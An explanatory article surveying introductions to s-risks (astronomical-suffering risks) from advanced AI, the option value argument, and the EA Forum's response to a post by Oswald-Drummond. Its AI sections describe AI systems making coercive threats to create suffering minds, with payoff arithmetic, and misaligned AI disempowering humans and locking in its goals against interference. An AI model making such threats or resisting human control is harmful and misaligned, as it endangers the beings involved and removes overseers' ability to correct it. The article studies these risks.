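# Winston Oswald-Drummond's introductions to s-risks from advanced AI

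## The talks and posts, and what an s-risk is

An s-risk, or "suffering risk", is a risk of events that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale. The term is used mainly in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and especially by members who care most about the far future. Many of these members work to prevent human extinction. A smaller number worry more about futures in which enormous numbers of beings exist and many of them suffer terribly, and they tend to see advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as the technology most likely to cause such a future.

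Winston Oswald-Drummond worked at the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a think tank, before becoming community manager at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group. Both organisations specialise in s-risks. At CLR he ran the S-risk Intro Fellowship, gave talks and hosted meetups. In *Winston Oswald-Drummond*, his profile on the charity-funding site Manifund, he describes his work at CLR as "worst-case AI safety". Neither description is dated. CLR advertised a fellowship called the S-risk Intro Fellowship in December 2021 and October 2023, according to posts listed on the *S-risk* page of the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion board, so he probably held the post around those years. By 2026 CLR's *Team* page listed Santeri Tani as research community manager, and CRS's *Team* page for July 2026 did not include Oswald-Drummond.

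There appears to be no public title, event page, recording or transcript for any of his talks, or any public account of how an audience responded. The interviews and videos in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Video & Audio Content* all feature its co-founders, Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding.

Oswald-Drummond's written record is thin, and the authorship of one post is uncertain. On 24 October 2023, someone using only the name Winston posted *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* on the EA Forum. The short post argues against relying on later generations to shut civilisation down if the future turns out badly. The first name and the subject both fit Oswald-Drummond, as do the thanks to David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, whose paper on s-risks CLR publishes. These details are decent circumstantial evidence that he wrote the post, but they don't confirm it.

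### The other introductions

Other people's introductions to s-risks are available in full, and they give a fair idea of what a newcomer learns. The best-documented talk is Max Daniel's *S-risks* (2017), which he published as a text alongside a video. He gave it at an Effective Altruism Global conference in Boston, to listeners new to the concept, on behalf of the Foundational Research Institute, which later became CLR. As far as he knew, the institute was then the only effective altruist organisation with an explicit focus on s-risks.

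*S-risks* (Baumann, 2017), a written introduction, followed within months. It started from the history of technology, which has sometimes caused vast suffering when combined with too little concern for others. Five years later Baumann published a book, *Avoiding the Worst*. He explained on the Center for Reducing Suffering site that no single comprehensive introduction existed, and that he wanted to interest longtermist effective altruists, who put most weight on the long-run future. The forum post announcing the book had 294 points by April 2026, and only one other post on the EA Forum's s-risks page, about malevolent actors, had more. Points are votes, which measure forum readers' interest better than their agreement.

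*Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, by DiGiovanni, is CLR's own long introduction. It came out in October 2023, a week before Winston's post, which quotes it at length. It is the most systematic of the free texts, setting out the premises someone would have to accept to make s-risks a priority and the objections to each.

Both organisations also teach. CLR announced its first introductory seminar in December 2020 and the fellowship a year later. It announced a Foundations Course and S-Risk Seminars in November 2024, and a Fundamentals Program in January 2026. CRS started its own introductory fellowship in July 2024 and took applications for another round until 8 January 2026. By the end of July 2026 it had reached the third week of an online course on suffering-focused ethics, the moral outlook behind most of its work.

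These organizations are small. The Center for Reducing Suffering has the equivalent of about three full-time staff, and in late 2026 it was trying to raise $100,000 by the following March to hire one or two researchers in AI or space governance. It also planned to open a working group, the S-risk and AI Governance Exchange, in January 2027. Introductory talks in this field are therefore partly a way to recruit people.

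### Two definitions

Writers on s-risks use two definitions, and Daniel's text contains both. In the talk, he defined an s-risk as a risk whose bad outcome would bring about "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. The note at the start of the written version defines s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. DiGiovanni uses the same phrase as the note and credits it to a 2016 paper by Althaus and Gloor.

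To calculate expected future suffering, one multiplies the suffering in each possible future by that future's probability and adds up the results. Althaus and Gloor's definition compares an outcome with this forecast, while Daniel's compares it with past suffering, which is a fixed quantity even if nobody can measure it.

The two definitions can give different results, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let all the suffering on Earth so far equal 1 unit. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interstellar civilisation containing 100 billion units of suffering, and that every other possible future contains comparatively little. Expected future suffering is then about 1 billion units. A catastrophe that would cause 1,000 units meets Daniel's definition, because that is a thousand times all the suffering on Earth so far. But it is only a millionth of expected future suffering, which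 makes it negligible under Althaus and Gloor's definition.

The stricter test makes sense because somebody with limited resources who hopes to improve the long-run future should look first at whatever contributes most to total expected suffering, which in this example is the interstellar civilisation. But it also means that people with different forecasts will disagree about which events count. If there were no interstellar civilisation and expected future suffering fell to 10 units, the same 1,000-unit catastrophe would easily qualify. Neither definition sets a threshold, so "vastly" and "significant" are matters of judgement.

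They differ on intensity too. Daniel requires the suffering to be severe. Read literally, Althaus and Gloor's phrase is about amounts, so a sufficiently enormous number of mild headaches might satisfy it. I doubt that anyone in the field has mild headaches in mind, and 

DiGiovanni closes the gap in practice by describing s-risks as cases in which large numbers of future beings undergo intense, involuntary suffering.

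Daniel described s-risks as roughly as severe as factory farming but far larger in scope. DiGiovanni cites figures of at least 10 billion land animals killed for meat each year since 1970, rising to about 70 billion by 2020. Factory farming to date cannot meet Daniel's definition of an s-risk, because it is part of the total suffering that an s-risk would have to exceed.

### Existential risk and extinction risk

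Daniel presented s-risks as a kind of existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined an existential risk as one that threatens to "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction risk covers only cases where humanity dies out. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that people often blur the two terms. A civilisation that survives for millions of years under a stagnant tyranny has avoided extinction but lost the best futures open to it.

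Daniel compared s-risks with other risks using two of Bostrom's dimensions: scope, or how many individuals an event affects, and severity, or how bad it is for each of them. A fatal car crash is severe but narrow in scope. Lifelong torture with no chance of escape is just as narrow and arguably more severe. Human extinction affects all future generations and removes everything of value. An s-risk is broader in scope than extinction because it could affect sentient life well beyond Earth, and more severe because it adds something bad instead of only removing what is good.

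Daniel revised his text in 2019 to note that s-risks may not all be existential risks. A universe could be one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering might regard this as humanity fulfilling its potential, and so not as an existential catastrophe, even though it contains suffering on an astronomical scale. Whether every s-risk is an existential risk therefore depends on what counts as humanity's potential, which is a moral question.

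S-risks and extinction can also coincide. An AI system that killed or permanently disempowered humanity might go on to create suffering. But work against one danger may do little about the other. Daniel gave the example of disaster shelters, which make survival more likely but don't much change what the future is like if people survive. He also gave a deliberately artificial example of the reverse, a guarantee that any superintelligent AI would shut down after 1,000 years. This would prevent suffering that lasted longer than that, but it would hardly reduce the risk of extinction, because the AI would still have ample time to kill everyone.

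### Whether the concern depends on suffering-focused ethics

The Center for Reducing Suffering describes suffering-focused ethics as "a family of moral views that gives special priority to reducing suffering". On milder views, an act that increases suffering is acceptable only if it also produces a much greater amount of good. Stricter views, such as some forms of negative utilitarianism, give the worst suffering lexical priority, meaning that no amount of happiness can make up for it.

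Both organisations have their roots in these views, but Daniel argued that s-risks also matter to people who don't share them. Every plausible value system, he said, treats suffering as bad, other things being equal, so everyone has some reason to prevent an enormous amount of it. This seems right, but it establishes little about how much priority s-risks should get. A classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, can agree that s-risks would be terrible and still spend every available dollar on preventing extinction.

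Daniel warned his audience against the tempting argument that the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, that s-risks are the worst risks, and that the best thing to do is therefore to prevent s-risks. The first premise is false because how much good an effort does also depends on how probable the risk is, how much anyone can reduce it, and how many people are already trying. A risk with zero probability, for example, deserves no effort however bad it would be.

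DiGiovanni gives several reasons to prioritize s-risks that don't require suffering-focused ethics in the strict sense. One is the Asymmetry in population ethics, the view that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. Someone can hold this view and still give great weight to the happiness of people who already exist. Another is moral uncertainty. People disagree widely about what makes a future good, but nearly all of them think severe suffering makes it worse, so a person unsure which theory is right may find preventing it a comparatively safe choice. A practical argument is that few people work on s-risks, so good opportunities are more likely to remain, and that averting the worst outcomes may be easier than building a utopia.

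Some evidence suggests that the underlying intuition is common. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites a 2022 study by Caviola and colleagues in which people generally gave only slightly more weight to misery than to happiness when told that the two were equally intense. However, evidence that people share an intuition does not show that it is correct.

The arguments on the other side are serious. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell holds that any adequate moral theory must recognise positive goods and rank a utopia above an empty void. Accepting this raises the value of survival and so strengthens the case for working to prevent extinction. S-risks would still be important, since a world of mass suffering is worse than either a utopia or a void. Moral uncertainty can also support preventing extinction, if one thinks that humanity should survive in order to work out what matters.

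For anyone who gives happiness and suffering similar weight, the importance of s-risks then depends largely on how likely they are. Daniel thought s-risks not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, while DiGiovanni considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction. These claims can both be true, because DiGiovanni is speaking only of the worst cases and Daniel of s-risks in general, but neither gives a number. Daniel insisted that his argument was not a Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell should govern how one lives. He based his estimate on technologies that people worried about AI already took seriously, and on the observation that wars and factory farms cause immense suffering even if no one wants it.

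## Three types of s-risk and how advanced AI could cause them

Any estimate of how likely s-risks are has to start with how they could happen. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts s-risks into three groups by cause. DiGiovanni uses the same groups, as does 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people in effective altruism.

### Baumann's typology

An incidental s-risk is vast suffering that is a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Baumann compares it to factory farming, where the cheapest way to produce meat makes animals miserable, although nobody is trying to hurt them. Factory farming today is too small to count as an s-risk, but an interstellar economy that depended on the labour of suffering digital minds might be large enough.

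An agential s-risk is vast suffering that someone causes on purpose. The simplest example is a sadistic dictator who controls advanced technology. Baumann adds hatred between groups and the desire for revenge as motives.

A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent. Wild animals on Earth suffer from hunger, disease and predators, and the same might be true on many other planets. Baumann would call the s-risk incidental if humans had brought the animals there while making the planets habitable. He worries least about natural s-risks, since there is no sign of life elsewhere and little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on this scale. DiGiovanni is slightly more cautious, because the absence of visible alien civilisations doesn't rule out sentient animals on some of the Milky Way's habitable planets, of which there may be billions.

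Threats are harder to classify. Suppose an AI system threatens to create millions of suffering minds unless a rival hands over some resources, and carries out the threat when the rival refuses. This is a little like factory farming, because the system takes no pleasure in suffering and would rather have had the resources. But a farmer would lose nothing if the animals stopped feeling pain, whereas the threat works only because the rival wants to prevent the suffering. The system uses suffering as a tool, so the harm is intentional. Baumann therefore discusses threats under agential s-risks, and 80,000 Hours does the same with "negative-sum strategic interactions" (contests that leave the participants worse off overall).

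The border between incidental and agential s-risks is less clear. Baumann counts harmful experiments on sentient beings as incidental, but a researcher who simulates torture victims to study trauma needs the suffering as much as the system making the threat does. 80,000 Hours lists indifference to other groups as a possible cause of agential s-risks, while Baumann treats indifference as typical of incidental ones. The distinction matters because a painless substitute that cost no more would remove the farmer's reason to cause suffering but would not stop a threat.

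No public text shows Oswald-Drummond using this typology. The closest passage in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, which he probably wrote, is a quotation from Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect most of what is bad about the future to come from "indifferent or malicious agents", such as misaligned AI. Indifferent agents would mostly cause incidental s-risks, and malicious agents would mostly cause agential ones.

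Baumann warns against taking the examples too seriously. People tend to overrate the likelihood of whatever they can easily picture, and medieval scholars could not have pictured the atomic bomb. The scenarios he lists might together make up a small fraction of s-risks, with the rest coming from causes nobody has thought of. The same caution applies to the three AI pathways below, which are the ones people have worked out in the most detail.

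### Conflict between AI systems

AI systems with different goals may compete for the same resources. Fighting destroys some of what they could have shared, so there is usually a deal that would leave both sides better off. DiGiovanni argues that they may fail to reach it, however intelligent they are. Political scientists have long studied why rational states go to war despite the destruction, and the same causes could lead AI systems into conflict. For example, each side may misjudge what the other will accept, or try to gain an advantage by making a demand it can't take back.

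An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Systems A and B are dividing resources worth 100 units, and a fight would leave each with 20. Before they negotiate, each can stay flexible or commit itself, perhaps by rewriting its own code, to accept nothing less than 70. Neither can see the other's choice. A flexible system will take any offer better than fighting.

| | B stays flexible | B commits to 70 |
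|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 30, B gets 70 |
| **A commits to 70** | A gets 70, B gets 30 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

Say each system thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other has committed. For A, committing is worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 70 = 50 units on average, while staying flexible is worth 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 50 = 42. So A commits. B reasons the same way, their demands add up to 140, and they fight. Each ends up with 20 units when it could have had 50. Staying flexible is better only if a system thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival has committed.

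This fight wastes resources, but it need not involve suffering. Threats make conflict especially dangerous. Suppose B cares about sentient beings and A doesn't, and A can use 5 units of resources to create a huge number of suffering minds. A demands 20 units from B in return for not doing so. If B refuses, A would rather keep its 5 units, so B has little reason to believe the threat unless A has committed to carrying it out.

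Let q be the probability that B gives in. A's expected gain from a binding threat is 20q − 5(1 − q), which is positive whenever q is greater than 0.2. The threat can therefore be worth making for A even if it fails almost four times in five, and A creates the suffering every time it fails.

B could protect itself with a policy of never giving in to threats, since A would then have nothing to gain by threatening it. But the policy works only if A learns of it and believes it before making the commitment. Caring about suffering also makes B a better target, because an indifferent system would ignore the threat.

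The example leaves out the possibility that AI systems could inspect each other's code, which may make them better than states at avoiding conflict. They might be able to verify promises that human governments have to take on trust, and the ability to make binding commitments would then help them keep a fair agreement. Whether advanced systems could do this is an open question. It is studied in a field called Cooperative AI, which DiGiovanni considers arguably a more robust way to reduce s-risks than work on aligning AI with human values. *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance*, a recent post by the Center for Reducing Suffering, also lists more intense conflict among the ways AI could increase suffering, along with misuse and the concentration of political or economic power.

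### Sentient simulations

An AI system could have ordinary reasons to simulate minds. Baumann suggests it might do so to understand human psychology or predict how other agents will behave. DiGiovanni imagines a civilisation that simulates the evolution of many kinds of life to learn what other civilisations it might meet in space. An accurate simulation of evolution would include countless generations of animals that starve or get eaten. People might also run simulations for entertainment. Gladiator fights once drew crowds, as Baumann points out, and violent video games are harmless to their characters only because the characters feel nothing.

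Several things would have to be true for this to cause an s-risk. A computer process must be capable of sentience, which philosophers dispute. The simulation must be detailed enough to contain a mind, not just a description of how one would behave. Some of that mind's experiences must be bad. And whoever runs the simulation must either have no painless way to get the same result or not care enough to use one.

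The risk depends heavily on how hard it is to avoid the suffering. If it is easy to design digital workers that don't suffer, DiGiovanni thinks an s-risk from digital labour is unlikely by default. If it is hard, some agents won't make the effort. Some researchers have argued that digital minds could be designed for happiness more efficiently than biological ones, which is a reason for optimism. This is less helpful for simulations of evolution, because removing the pain would make them less accurate.

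Baumann also raises the possibility that sufficiently complex AI systems that learn from rewards are capable of suffering. His reasoning is that evolution gave animals pain, which suggests that learning may be more efficient with negative signals as well as positive ones. This argument is weak as it stands, because a negative number in a training program is not obviously painful to anything, and evolution's use of pain doesn't show that engineers would have to use it.

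The number of simulated minds could be enormous because software is easy to copy and a civilisation that settled space would have far more energy and material for computers than exists on Earth. If a system ran a simulation of 10 billion minds a million times with slightly different starting conditions, the total would be 10 quadrillion minds, over a million times the number of people alive today. These minds might also run much faster than biological ones, fitting more experience into the same period.

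Concern about AI welfare was fringe a few years ago, but the Center for Reducing Suffering now describes it as "fast becoming mainstream". Its post *The AI Welfare Question* discusses a 2024 paper by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and others, who argue that uncertainty about whether some AI systems will deserve moral consideration is enough to make their welfare a real policy issue. If governments and companies accepted this, they might be less likely to run harmful simulations later. But the argument starts from uncertainty, so it is not evidence that digital minds can suffer.

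### Misaligned values

A misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its makers would endorse, could cause suffering without being hostile to anyone. Most goals an AI could have give no weight to suffering, as DiGiovanni notes, so most alignment failures would probably produce a system that is indifferent to it. Such a system might still run vast numbers of suffering minds if they helped it carry out its plans. That would be an incidental s-risk, and the system would have no reason to continue once it found a more efficient method.

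A system with the goal of causing suffering would keep looking for ways to cause more of it. DiGiovanni describes several ways developers might create such a system by accident. Training could favour spiteful or vengeful behaviour, as evolution did in some humans. A system trained on human writing could also pick up vengefulness from it, and Bing's chatbot showed signs of this in 2023.

S-risks could also come from a "near miss", in which developers almost succeed in giving an AI good values. To make an AI reduce suffering, they have to make suffering important to its decisions, and a small mistake could then make the AI increase suffering instead. OpenAI once meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible. An AI might also care about sentient minds but have a mistaken idea of happiness, and so fill the universe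 with minds that suffer. Neither mistake could happen with a system that ignored sentient minds altogether.

Slightly better alignment could therefore make some of the worst outcomes more likely, even if perfect alignment would prevent them. An AI that obeys its owner isn't necessarily safe either. Psychologists have found that sadism tends to go with psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. DiGiovanni infers that people who want others to suffer may be unusually good at manipulation and keen to gain power. An obedient AI would be extremely useful to them. He accepts that alignment would remove the danger of an uncontrolled AI and give people more time to think, but he doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks.

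### Whether intelligence would lead to better values

Winston, the EA Forum user who is probably Oswald-Drummond, argued in a series of comments against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out for itself that suffering is bad. He allowed that intelligence and good values might be correlated in practice, but thought that intelligent agents "could have basically any random values". In his view, even if there are moral truths and an AI discovers them, it doesn't have to care about them. It could know that its values were crude and opposed to human ones without being mistaken about anything. He referred to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

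It is unclear which post he was answering, or when. His replies suggest that the other person expected powerful AI systems to end up with nuanced values like humanity's. Bentham's Bulldog (2023), a pseudonymous blogger, made a detailed case for a similar view that April in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*. He thought it about 85 per cent likely that some things are objectively worth pursuing. He argued that a vastly intelligent AI would discover this just as it would discover mathematical truths, and that if it were fully rational it would give up making paperclips and pursue pleasure instead. He still put the probability that the orthogonality thesis is true at about one half.

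Bentham's Bulldog relied on an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. Such a man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. The blogger thought a really rational person would see how arbitrary this was and stop. Chappell replied in a comment on the post that the man's reasoning might be flawless even though his preference was crazy. Reasoning can make a set of beliefs more coherent, but there may be many coherent sets, and most starting points might never lead to the true one. The blogger answered that reasoning can also reveal new truths.

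Chappell's reply seems stronger, at least as a warning against relying on intelligence to make AI safe. Without denying that moral truths exist, Chappell explains why a very capable system could still miss them. Winston went further, since he thought a system could find moral truths and still not be motivated by them.

None of this makes bad values likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, another EA Forum post, points out that such arguments establish only that almost any combination of intelligence and motivation is possible. Many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which would support the much stronger conclusion that alignment is extremely unlikely to succeed. Winston avoided this mistake by allowing for a correlation, but he didn't say how strong it might be.

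He also discussed value lock-in, a state in which one set of values controls the future and can no longer be changed. DiGiovanni explains that AI might cause this because a system that judges every plan by its current goals will usually try to keep those goals and pass them on to its successors. If the first system able to do this also defeated its rivals and prevented humans from interfering, its goals could last for a very long time.

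Winston wasn't sure that this would happen, because powerful AI systems might be so widely distributed that none could take over everything. He added that locking in humane values would still be a lock-in, and he doubted that anyone could give AI systems values that satisfied everybody, since people would probably disagree even with perfect information. A world of many powerful systems would be less exposed to one system's bad values. However, those systems would have to bargain with one another, so threats and failed negotiations could do the most harm there.

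### How likely s-risks are

The main objection to prioritizing s-risks is that they may be very improbable. 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction are much less likely than extinction, which is partly why it concentrates on extinction. Agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering, and there may be strong incentives to prevent such disasters. DiGiovanni adds that there is no direct evidence for s-risks and that most intelligent beings would rather use the future for other things than fill it with misery. But 80,000 Hours is not confident in its guess, because it thinks fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on s-risks.

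The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that the probability of s-risks is still too high to ignore. It starts from Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an infinite reward tomorrow for $100 today. One way to justify refusing is to treat extremely small probabilities as zero, but the post argues that the probability of s-risks is not small enough to treat this way.

Its main reason is that there are many separate routes to an s-risk. If digital minds turned out to be impossible, for instance, industrial animal farming could still spread through space. *S-risks fates worse than extinction* likewise argues that stories which sound unlikely individually can be worrying together. Ten independent routes with a 1 per cent chance each would combine to about 10 per cent. But if each had a one in a million chance, the total would be only about one in 100,000, so the number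 of routes matters little unless some of them are reasonably likely on their own. The routes are also not fully independent, since many require space settlement, advanced AI or both.

Like Daniel, the Center for Reducing Suffering points out that the causes of vast suffering are already familiar, and that new technology could extend their reach. This makes the evidence for s-risks better than the strangeness of the scenarios might suggest, although the same history includes the abolition of slavery in most countries and other cases where people reduced suffering once they had the means and the will. *S-risks fates worse than extinction* notes that H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in 1914, long before anyone built one. That is a fair reason not to dismiss an idea because it sounds like science fiction, but most science fiction inventions have never become real.

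As with Daniel's and DiGiovanni's estimates, the disagreement is partly about which outcomes to count. 80,000 Hours estimates the chance of futures worse than extinction, and it accepts that the future could contain vastly more suffering than Earth has seen so far because there may be so many more individuals. The Center for Reducing Suffering similarly says that a disaster affecting a tiny fraction of a huge civilisation could still cause astronomical suffering. But anyone who thinks the happiness in such a civilisation outweighs the suffering would still prefer it to extinction, so showing that such a future is likely would do little to change minds at 80,000 Hours.

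## The option value argument and how the EA Forum responded

The option value argument is a case for preventing extinction first, even if we can't tell whether the long-run future will be good or bad. Extinction is final, but a surviving humanity can keep studying the question and shut everything down later if the answer is bad. If the argument works, we can put survival first without settling how likely s-risks are or how much happiness would make up for them. Winston, probably Oswald-Drummond, wrote *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* to explain why he didn't find the argument very strong.

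### Where the argument comes from

Economists use the idea of option value for decisions that people can postpone but not reverse. *Option value an introductory guide*, an EA Forum post, borrows an example from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773 on average, even though the firm gives up a year of sales. The option to wait is worth the difference, $173, because it lets the firm learn the new price before deciding whether to build.

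Bostrom and the philosopher William MacAskill applied similar reasoning to the survival of humanity. Rozendal quotes both in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* (2019), an excerpt from a master's thesis. Bostrom argued that people who are deeply uncertain about their ultimate aims should protect humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. MacAskill wrote that a surviving humanity would always have the option of letting itself go extinct or, more realistically, of greatly reducing its population. People who make this argument often also propose a "long reflection", a period of careful moral deliberation before irreversible decisions such as space settlement.

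The option value argument appeals to people torn between moral views. It holds that our descendants will work out whether suffering-focused ethics is correct. If it is, they will leave space alone or settle it very cautiously, and if not, they can build a wonderful civilisation. Either way, keeping humanity alive seems to have almost no downside.

### Winston's reply

Winston questions who would be in a position to use the option. People need enough control over events to stop a bad future. They also need to care about the victims enough to give up whatever they gain from the situation. And they need to coordinate, because a few holdouts could carry on after everyone else had quit.

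The worst futures are likely to lack these things. If their inhabitants could reflect carefully and agree to stop, Winston asked, "why would these worlds be so dystopian?" In a world run by a sadistic dictator, the dictator could end the suffering but doesn't want to, and the victims can't. Under a misaligned AI, humans might have no say. Survival therefore keeps the option open mainly in futures where there is little need for it.

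From this Winston concluded that altruists can't rely on future people to prevent s-risks by default, and that some resources should go towards preventing the worst outcomes in advance. He said this was not a reason to consider increasing extinction risk, and that readers should instead devote some effort to "increasing the quality of the future conditional on humanity surviving".

This conclusion is modest, since "some effort" could be a small share of the movement's resources, and the post doesn't show that reducing s-risks should take priority over preventing extinction. Winston added in a footnote that even in a fairly good future he wouldn't expect people to think the question through and act together on the answer, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

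### A worked example

Invented numbers show how much the objection matters. Suppose that if humanity survives, its future could be good, bad or terrible. Extinction has a value of 0, and if people stop a future, they do so early enough that its value is also 0.

| Future | Probability | Value | Contribution if nobody can stop it | Gain if people always stop it | Gain with realistic chances of stopping it |
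|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.7 | +10 | +7 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.2 | −5 | −1 | +1 | +0.9 |
| Terrible | 0.1 | −30 | −3 | +3 | +0.03 |
| **Total** | 1 | | **+3** | **+4** | **+0.93** |

Without any option to stop, survival is worth 3 on average. If people could always stop a bad or terrible future, the option would add 4, more than doubling the value of survival. In the last column, they succeed with probability 0.9 in the bad future and only 0.01 in the terrible one, so the option adds 0.93. Only 0.03 of that comes from stopping the terrible future, although that future accounts for three quarters of the expected harm.

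The option still raises the value of survival by almost a third, so it is worth having. But cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth about 0.04, while shifting one percentage point of probability from the terrible future to the good one would be worth about 0.4, ten times as much. Somebody who thinks survival is good on balance might therefore still want to work on the quality of the future. The comparison doesn't settle where the money should go, because one of these changes might be far harder to achieve than the other.

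The objection matters even more to a person who values the good future at 0. For that person, survival is worth −4 with no option to stop, 0 with a perfect option, and −3.07 with the realistic one. The claim that this person has nothing to lose is true only if the option is perfect.

### What the post takes from earlier writers

Winston credited most of this to other people, and most of the post is quotations. The longest discussion is by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They consider deciding not to settle space, a less drastic option than ending civilisation. Even this requires future people to have good values, know what settlement would be like, be willing to pass up large economic gains, and prevent any group from setting out on its own. The option has value only if future people pass a threshold on all of these counts.

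Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the problem with made-up numbers. On a moral view that gives priority to preventing harm, space settlement by indifferent agents is worth −100. Settlement by good agents is worth −10, since even they would cause some harm. Good agents who came to hold this view would choose not to settle space, so the −10 becomes 0. The −100 doesn't change, because indifferent agents would settle space anyway. In a separate model, where the value of the future has a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the value of the option at 0.07.

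Yet they still think that reducing extinction risk is good on most moral views that judge actions by their consequences, for reasons that don't depend on option value. If humanity died out, another species, aliens or an uncontrolled AI might settle space instead, perhaps with worse results. Work against extinction also tends to promote peace and international coordination, which helps in futures where humanity would have survived anyway.

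Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018) is about moral views mainly concerned with preventing bad things, including suffering-focused ethics. Some people had told him that, because of option value, even a 1 to 20 per cent credence in more optimistic views was enough to make preventing extinction the top priority. Gloor replied that this advice would have people act on a suffering-focused view only where it matters least, when wise and compassionate people are already in charge. He expected most future suffering to come from things going wrong unexpectedly and passing a point of no return, when it would be too late to consult anyone's considered moral opinion.

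Gloor conceded that option value makes preventing extinction "quite a bit" more important. There would still be some harm to prevent even after a long reflection. Our descendants will also know more, and might discover that doing nothing allows more suffering than anyone had realised. And if many people eventually adopt an optimistic moral view, that is some evidence that the future will be good by that view's standards. He thought option value became highly relevant for anyone with a reasonably large credence in optimistic views. Winston quoted this passage in full, so readers of his post can see that one of his main sources holds a more moderate position than the title suggests.

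The quotation from DiGiovanni describes two ways to lose the option. If people settle space before they have reflected together, the distances between their civilisations could make it very hard to coordinate later. If AI systems permanently disempower humans, they can't choose at all, and the AI systems might also cause s-risks. DiGiovanni allows that this second danger is a reason to work on preventing AI takeover, but not necessarily a stronger one than the reason to work on s-risks directly, if s-risks are easier to avert.

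### The comments

By April 2026 the post had 138 points and 7 comments, according to a listing on the EA Forum, compared with 130 points for the announcement of DiGiovanni's guide. Five of the comments came from readers, and the other two were an automatic summary and Winston's only reply. None of the reader comments defended the option value argument against him, and several extended his argument.

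One reader observed that keeping options open also leaves open the possibility of losing control and ending up in a worst-case future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz avoid this problem by counting only the option of deciding, for moral reasons, not to settle space, which they think is very unlikely to do harm. But nobody can preserve that option alone, because if humanity survives to make that decision, it could also decide to settle space.

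The same reader doubted that a long reflection was feasible or even desirable, because it would require strict limits on what people do in the meantime, and civilisation is more likely to follow its immediate interests than a common plan. Even if it happened, people might not agree at the end, or malevolent individuals might hijack the process. Trying to arrange it would also take time away from more urgent problems. Others on the forum are more hopeful. In *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?*, Arel (2025) treated reflection as a possible rival to work on extinction, though this was a draft for reviewers and he did not yet endorse its conclusions.

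Another commenter thought that futures under reflective human control could be terrible too, because many humans have values they find horrifying. Such people might accept enormous suffering in exchange for enormous happiness, punish wrongdoers or outsiders severely, or care more about free will than about preventing harm. The commenter compared this to AI systems that want to fill the universe with paperclips pausing for a long reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue. On this view, the option is worth much less to someone who must trust all of humanity to choose well than to the person who will make the choice.

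This commenter goes further than Winston, who argued that the people in charge of the worst futures would be unable or unwilling to do the right thing. The commenter expects people to do the wrong thing after thinking hard about it. How worrying that is depends on whether moral reflection tends to lead people to the same views, which is an open question in philosophy.

Rozendal linked to the thesis, which sorts futures by whether people are able to change course and whether they are motivated to. The option has value only where both are true, and such futures are mostly good already. In some exceptions, wise and powerful people might discover that their future was going to be bad and find no better remedy than extinction, or a small group of altruists might end a terrible civilisation. But a small group could equally end a civilisation with a wonderful future.

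The only comment that drew a reply was about terminology. Winston had originally written "existential risk", and defined it to include undesirable lock-ins that fall short of an s-risk. A reader pointed out that preventing these lock-ins seems good whether or not the future is good on balance, so preventing them didn't belong in the same argument as preventing extinction. Winston agreed and said he would edit the post, which now refers to extinction risk. He explained that he had wanted to answer people who think that preventing milder lock-ins now will leave future people free to prevent s-risks. He also raised a minor objection, that a bad lock-in might still be better than nothing if it prevented a worse one.

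The last reader wanted a different title, something like "The option value argument for preventing extinction doesn't work", because the existing one could give people the impression that keeping options open never works, or that preventing extinction is the standard way to do it. The complaint is fair, since Winston's reasoning applies to one use of option value, and people who want to avoid an early lock-in of bad values are also trying to preserve options. Winston didn't reply, and the title has stayed the same.

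### How later posts used it

Later posts that link to Winston's include a reading list on the long reflection and a thread about valuable and underrated posts of 2023, both from March 2024. The links show that people found the post useful as a reference, but not that they all agreed with it.

In March 2025 the forum held an Existential Choices Debate Week, and the announcement linked to the post. Participants voted on whether, at the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of extinction or to increase the value of futures in which humanity survives. Winston had argued that the second kind of work deserves some effort, while participants were voting on which kind should get additional effort. One contributor worried that improvements to values or institutions would wear off over the centuries, whereas extinction is permanent. Another replied that a lasting lock-in this century was considerably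 more likely than extinction, and that lock-in would make early improvements last too.
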